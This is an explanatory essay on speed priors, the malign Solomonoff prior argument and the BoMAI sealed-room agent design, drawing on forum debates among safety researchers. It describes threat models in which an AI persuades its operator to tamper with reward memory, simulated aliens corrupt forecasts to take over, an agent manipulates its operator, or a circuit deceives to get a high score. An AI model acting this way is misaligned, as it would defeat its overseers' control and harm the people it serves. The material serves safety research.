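On a quantum reference machine, and with a predictor that keeps losing, the ideal prior comes to favour a program that simulates our universe and everyone in it. This part of the 2010 argument holds. A program can hold most of the prior's weight without anyone running it, but an algorithm that approximated AIXI by running all programs for longer and longer would eventually run this one too.

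No machine inside the universe could get that far. Lloyd estimates that the universe has performed at most about 10^120 operations, and simulating its history would take at least that many, even on a computer that used all the matter in the universe.

AIXItl is no more practical. Searching all agents of up to 400 bits to choose one action would take more operations than the universe has ever performed, since 2^400 exceeds 10^120. The 5,600-bit world program is far longer, so a blind search would never find it. Real machines can improve enormously without getting any closer to AIXI by this route.

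Every real reasoner therefore has a hard limit on computation that rules out running the exact world program. It must choose among shortcuts, some of which simulate small parts of the world. Engineers simulate the air flowing around a wing because no simple formula describes it well, but they can estimate an aircraft's range with a formula. A superintelligence would have reason to run a detailed simulation where faster models mispredict something that affects its rewards and the gain in accuracy is worth the extra computing time.

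The 2010 argument has a much stronger conclusion, that machines will simulate whole inhabited worlds whatever their goals. AIXI does not support this. If a model that takes little computation predicts the rewards correctly, it leads to the same action as a perfect simulation and leaves computing time for something else. A machine might still create worlds for their own sake, but then its goals would explain the simulations, and the argument was supposed to work for any goals.

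Concluding that we almost certainly live in a simulation also requires an estimate of how many simulated observers there will be, which AIXI's definition does not provide. That number would depend on how much computing power future machines have, what they predict, and how often a detailed simulation of people improves those predictions enough over a faster model to justify the extra computation.

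## Predicting a human when costly models are penalised

Real machines cannot run the exact world program, so they have to predict with something faster. This matters for safety when the predictions guide a machine's actions, because two programs that agree on all past data can lead to different actions. Suppose a human operator scores an AI system's answers by typing a number into its computer. One program forecasts the number the operator will type, and another forecasts the number the computer's memory will hold a year later. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the two numbers are equal, so past data cannot distinguish the programs. But a system that plans with the second program would gain by getting somebody to change the memory.

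A penalty on slow programs might remove the second program, since it has to simulate the world for an extra year. But it might also exclude the true model and leave the most weight on a fast program that contains a mind with its own goals.

### Simulated worlds that forecast ours

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that some of the heaviest programs in the Solomonoff prior M may simulate other universes, whose inhabitants choose the forecasts. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) fleshes the argument out. It runs roughly as follows:

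1. Some of the short programs in M simulate universes with simple laws. Running time is free, so intelligent life has as long as it needs to evolve in them.
2. Each program reads its output off some part of the universe it simulates, such as a certain row of cells. Inhabitants who understand universal priors may guess which part that is and learn to control it.
3. They may also realise that people in other universes base important decisions on M. Whoever controls the output can influence those people.
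4. A program that makes wrong forecasts loses its weight. The inhabitants therefore forecast correctly until a decision they care about comes up, and then give whatever forecast suits them.

The direct world program contains our laws and the bits that locate the camera. The roundabout program forecasts the same camera feed, but contains the laws of the inhabitants' universe, the place where the output appears, and enough bits to specify which of their many targets this output is meant for. If the inhabitants divide their attention among universes roughly as M does, specifying our laws takes about as many bits as it does in the direct program. But locating the record takes fewer bits, because the inhabitants consider only universes in which somebody uses a universal prior, and only forecasts on which something important depends.

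With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

| | Direct world program | Program with inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of our universe | 5,000 bits | 4,900 bits |
| Locating the record | 600 bits | 50 bits |
| The other universe and its output | none | 350 bits |
| Total | 5,600 bits | 5,300 bits |

Here the program with inhabitants has 2^300 times the weight of the other program. If the other universe took 750 bits instead of 350, the program without inhabitants would have 2^100 times the weight. Nobody knows any of these lengths to within a few hundred bits, so the argument describes a possibility and doesn't prove which program has more weight.

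Two of the steps, the evolution of life and the choice of targets, need an enormous running time. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, the inhabitants choose targets by sampling civilisations at random, picking out the data to which those civilisations apply Solomonoff induction, and weighing each case by what they would gain from corrupting the forecast. With enough computing power, they could do this literally, by running simulations.

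A logarithmic time penalty does little to stop the inhabitants' program from winning. If simulating our universe takes 10^120 steps on a quantum machine, the penalty is about 400 bits. If the inhabitants' program takes 10^30 times longer, because a computer inside their universe has to simulate ours, its penalty is about 500 bits, and its lead over the direct simulation falls from 300 bits to 200. A hard cap below 10^120 steps excludes both programs, though a smaller simulated world whose inhabitants use quick approximations might still fit under it.

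### What a false forecast costs

The convergence theorem for M limits how many errors simulated civilisations can cause. If a deterministic program of 5,600 bits generates the data, M makes at most 5,600 errors, however many programs in the sum simulate civilisations. One critic of the argument concludes that, given enough data, these programs can no longer influence anything.

That is right about the long run, but the theorem doesn't limit when the errors happen, and a single false forecast at a critical moment could be enough. The theorem also assumes that a computable process generates the data. If people act on M's forecasts, the data depend on M, which isn't computable, so the guarantee no longer applies. The critic accepts this and says the danger lies in particular uses of the prior rather than in the prior itself.

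Later replies discuss whether any of this applies to machines that only approximate M. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), a question the blogger nostalgebraist posted on the forum LessWrong, led to a discussion of computing power. The inhabitants have to understand the prior well enough to control it while using less computing power than it takes to run it. One reply was that such gaps are common, because nearly every problem has algorithms of very different efficiency.

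In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth gives the argument some credence, with many reservations. Solomonoff induction doesn't account for the predictor being a computer inside the world it predicts, and Wyeth thinks an attacker might exploit that omission. A commenter on the post expected the argument to fail once somebody tried to formalise it, and added that any robot we could build would use an approximation, which the argument might or might not cover.

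Another defence of the argument doesn't require the machine to run a simulation. A machine that prefers short explanations of its own observations, and reasons well enough to estimate what the inhabitants of simple universes would do, might conclude that it is in one of their simulations and act accordingly. If so, penalising running time would not protect against this, and neural networks could be vulnerable too. This is an intuition, and it assumes that anyone could make such estimates with any confidence.

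### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, penalise costly models as part of a safety design. They worry that a sufficiently capable reward-maximising agent would seize control of the reward and neutralise anyone who might interfere. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1.

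The interaction is divided into episodes, and in each one the agent maximises only that episode's reward. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and all its remaining rewards are zero. The agent therefore can't affect the outside world in time to change a reward it is maximising. This assumes that the agent can't affect anything outside the room while the door is closed. In the forum thread that first presented the design, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen sketched a glass box inside layers of vacuum and concrete, where the operator types by blocking laser beams. One participant still didn't trust any box to contain a superintelligence that might know more physics than we do.

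The agent also has to learn that the world outside the room is irrelevant. From experience, it might learn a model in which its reward is read from the computer's memory a year later. Under that model, the best plan could be to persuade the operator to build something that takes power outside the room and then edits the memory. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards don't depend on anything outside the room that the current episode's actions can affect. A benign model may still simulate the outside world between episodes, since it has to predict the operator's state on returning.

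In each episode the agent plans with the one model that has the highest weight among those that fit its record. Existing speed priors don't suit this rule. One of them, S_Kt, gives every infinite sequence zero weight. A mixture can still predict well, but as far as Cohen could tell, prediction fails when the agent has to pick one model. The design therefore needed a new prior that penalises models that use more computing resources but still gives the true model positive weight.

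Using only the heaviest model also helps against simulated inhabitants, because the programs that contain them can't combine their weight. In a mixture, many such programs could together hold a dangerous share of the weight, and Cohen thought a tenth or even a fiftieth might be enough.

### From running time to memory

The prior went through three versions. Each version multiplies a model's weight by β^ℓ, where ℓ is the model's allowance of some resource and β is between 0 and 1.

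| Version | How it penalises complexity | What ℓ measures |
|---|---|---|
| First forum version, 2019 | Shortest program that prints the model's description | Computation steps per episode |
| Revision of May 2019 | Number of states in the model's Turing machine | Computation steps per episode |
| Published version, 2020 | Left open | Memory cells used during an episode |

This penalty is a fixed number of bits per step, which makes it much harsher than a logarithmic one. With β = 0.999, each step adds about 0.0014 bits, so a model that needs 10^15 steps per episode is penalised by 1.4 trillion bits. But the penalty doesn't grow with the number of episodes, while a more accurate model's advantage does, so the true model eventually outweighs less accurate models. If it gained ten bits on them per episode and each episode lasted an hour, this would take about 16 million years.

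Christiano found a loophole in the first version, which penalised the computation used to run a model but not the computation used to produce its description. A short program could simulate physics, work out the right response to every possible sequence of actions in the first N episodes, and print a model that looks the responses up. The lookup model runs quickly, and its description is longer than that of physics by only a few bits plus the bits needed to specify N. Christiano calculated that, with 10^15 steps per episode, the speed penalty would have no effect until N exceeded the busy beaver number for a trillion bits. Cohen conceded the point. In the May revision, a huge table needs a huge number of states, which the prior penalises directly.

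Both 2019 versions also needed an unusual precaution. After each episode, a random draw decides whether the operator must take an amnesia-inducing drug before leaving. A model that predicts the memory's contents a year later has to compute what the operator does outside before the draw that affects it. If the model assumes the wrong outcome, it wastes some of that computation. If each wrong assumption wastes at least 1,000 steps (an invented figure) and the chance of amnesia is one half, the model needs at least 500 extra steps per episode on average. With β = 0.99, the penalty for these steps is about 7 bits, which a slightly shorter description could offset. With β = 0.5, the penalty is 500 bits.

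The published version penalises memory use instead, and drops the drug. The idea is that a model in which the outside affects the reward has to keep track of the outside while it simulates the room, whereas a benign model needs less memory during the episode because it can wait until the end to simulate the outside.

### What the theorems say

Cohen and colleagues prove two kinds of result, both assuming that the true environment is among the models the agent considers. The first concerns ability. A human explorer, also locked in, sometimes chooses the actions instead of the agent, with a probability proportional to how much the agent expects to learn. This probability goes to zero, the agent's forecasts for its own behaviour and the explorer's converge to the true probabilities, and in the long run the agent's reward is at least as high as the explorer's. Cohen and colleagues expect it to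 be far higher, but they don't prove that.

The second kind concerns safety. In the May 2019 version, if β is small enough and each model gets enough spare computation, then with probability one there comes an episode after which the agent always plans with a benign model. The proof needs three further assumptions:

- Every wrong guess about the amnesia wastes at least a fixed number of steps.
- A model that switches between different routines at different times, or for different actions, has a lower prior weight than a model that uses one of those routines throughout.
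- If a model matches the agent's actual experience, the only short English description of what it does is that it simulates some feature of the real world.

None of these assumptions is a theorem, and the last two are hard to check because they refer to descriptions in English. The published version replaces the first two with the assumption that malign models need more memory, which Cohen reports the team investigated empirically. The conclusion then holds with probability close to one instead of exactly one.

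Even a "benign" agent has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are true. Wei Dai, another participant in the thread, worried that it might talk the operator into harmful ideas, which the operator would then spread outside. Cohen replied that the agent would gain nothing from their spread and so wouldn't aim for it, which makes a catastrophe less likely but doesn't rule it out.

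The theorems also don't establish how many episodes must pass before the agent is safe. Christiano pointed out that a result about the limit doesn't need the amnesia, because a model can cause trouble only by making forecasts that differ from the true ones, and it loses weight each time, so it can do this only finitely often. Cohen answered that the design was meant to work without any dangerous behaviour along the way. The argument for safety in the early episodes is informal. The agent should learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there.

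### Fast aliens and slow physics

Wei Dai's main objection won the largest prize in the thread, $120. On a classical reference machine, the penalty on exact quantum physics is so large that the true model will not gain the most weight within any realistic number of episodes. The heaviest model might then be an alien superintelligence that runs quickly on a classical machine. It would predict the operator with methods it had invented, and at some point make the agent print something that manipulates the operator and lets the aliens take over.

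Cohen first observed that the theorem allows for this. The true model is slow, but its running time per episode still has some fixed limit, and aliens could cause trouble only finitely many times. Wei Dai replied that even one time could be disastrous.

Cohen's main reply compares two programs. Program A is whatever method the aliens use to predict the operator. Program B simulates the aliens, who run A and at some point betray the user. B does everything A does and more, so it is slower and should get less weight. Wei Dai accepted that B is slower but pointed out that it may be shorter, because a good classical algorithm for predicting a human might take far more bits to write down than a mind able to invent it.

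This example uses invented figures to show what the disagreement depends on. A is a million bits long and takes 10^9 steps per episode, while B is 10,000 bits long and takes twice as many steps. Exact physics is 5,600 bits long and takes 10^15 steps, a generously low estimate for a classical machine.

| Charge per step | A, predictor alone | B, aliens | Exact physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 bits | 11 million bits | about 20 million bits | about 10^13 bits |
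| 0.000001 bits | about 1 million bits | 12,000 bits | about 10^9 bits |

At the higher penalty, A beats the aliens, but exact physics needs about ten trillion bits of evidence to catch up. At the lower penalty, exact physics needs only a billion bits, but the aliens are ahead until then. A and B change places at a penalty of about 0.001 bits per step, which adds up to a trillion bits for exact physics. A logarithmic penalty would reduce B's lead by only one bit, leaving it almost 990,000 bits ahead.

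The size of B's slowdown therefore matters a lot. Cohen was 97% confident that running an algorithm inside a simulated world at least doubles its running time, and 75% confident that evolved life would cause an extreme slowdown. Wei Dai answered that the program with the most weight needn't evolve anything, because it could contain an artificial mind that was coded directly. Christiano added that on some reference machines such a mind could write new code and run it at full speed.

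Christiano also restated the objection without aliens. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits and a good fast approximation takes many more. A program that lists the approximation must include all of its bits, while a program that contains a scientist needs only the bits for the laws and the scientist, who then derives the approximation. Cohen thought that a search routine with no goals could also derive it, and that adding a betrayal to the routine would only make it longer. Christiano doubted that such a routine could be both quick and simple without being the worrying kind of reasoner. The thread ends without settling this, and both argued only from intuition.

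Cohen suggested starting in practice with a β so small that the agent is useless, since the model with the most weight then outputs little more than coin tosses, and raising it slowly. On a machine with a fixed limit on computation, the best approximation within that limit would replace the true model. Cohen thought the safety theorem would still hold, but called the reasoning shaky. Wei Dai asked how anyone would know when to stop raising β, given that the agent might become dangerous before it becomes useful.

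The published prior penalises memory but not time, and the thread doesn't discuss how this changes the objection. A classical machine can compute the probabilities for a quantum system by adding up its possible histories one at a time, which takes exponential time but only polynomial memory. Exact physics therefore no longer incurs an exponential penalty. The aliens' thinking time is also unpenalised, so only the memory taken up by their minds or their world counts against them.

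### Can a time charge keep optimisers out?

In this debate, an optimiser is a program, or part of one, that searches for outputs that serve some goal. In 2018 a contributor to an AI alignment forum argued that a speed prior gives no advantage to programs that contain optimisers. The contributor assumed that a program can be intelligent only by brute-force search or by containing knowledge that shortens the search, and that each extra bit of knowledge at best halves the search time.

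Suppose the right answer to a problem has 40 bits. A program can store it by adding 40 bits to its length. An optimiser that tries all 2^40 possibilities is penalised 40 bits for its running time, plus the length of its search code. Building in knowledge that cuts the search to 2^30 steps adds at least 10 bits to the optimiser's length, so its total penalty doesn't fall. The optimiser's penalty is therefore at least as large as that of the program that just stores the answer. The contributor presented this argument as a sketch that might inspire real mathematics, and doubted its main assumption.

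A commenter gave a counterexample in which every program receives as input a system of linear equations with 1,000 unknown bits. Trying all solutions takes up to 2^1000 steps, and storing the solution takes 1,000 bits. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school, takes about a billion steps, which adds a penalty of 30 bits. If its code has 500 bits, the total is 530, so the program that computes the solution gets more prior weight than the one that stores it. The code also stays the same length however many unknowns there are.

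The commenter granted that the assumption is more plausible for problems with no known fast method, but doubted that intelligence is like that. If it were, any intelligent program would have an enormous description, and nobody could build one except by brute force. Gaussian elimination is a counterexample to the general claim that searching is never penalised less than storing the answer, but it has no goals and poses no threat, so it doesn't show that dangerous optimisers get much weight in the prior.

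The argument is also weaker when a program needs more than one answer. Storing a hundred 40-bit answers takes 4,000 bits. Finding them all by brute force takes a hundred times 2^40 steps, which adds only 47 bits under a logarithmic penalty, and the program needs the search code just once. Even the crudest optimiser therefore scores much better than a stored list. A fixed penalty per step would reverse this, because the total penalty for a hundred trillion steps would be very large.

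A stricter rule penalises the size of a circuit. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, where each gate works once per input, so every operation adds to the circuit's size. Suppose a million gates compute whether to cooperate with the user and give the same answer on every input. A smaller circuit replaces those gates with the answer. By this reasoning, the smallest circuit that predicts the operator would not contain aliens who think about when to betray anyone.

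An ordinary program penalised for both length and running time doesn't have this property, because a loop lets a short piece of code perform many operations. Such a program incurs a much smaller penalty for computing a million bits of pi than for storing them, whereas a circuit would need at least as many gates to compute them as to contain them. Similarly, deriving a long list of facts about human behaviour each time may incur a smaller penalty than storing the list, in which case the program keeps the code that derives it.

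Christiano asked whether minimal circuits avoid all such problems, and in the 2019 thread he still called the question open. The argument above removes only reasoning whose result never changes. If a circuit has to plan differently for each input, the planning stays, and so does whatever goal guides it. Suppose "get a high score" takes fewer gates to encode than "give a true answer", and both goals produce the same output on every input used to select the circuit. The smallest circuit would then contain the first goal, and it might deceive the operator on new inputs.
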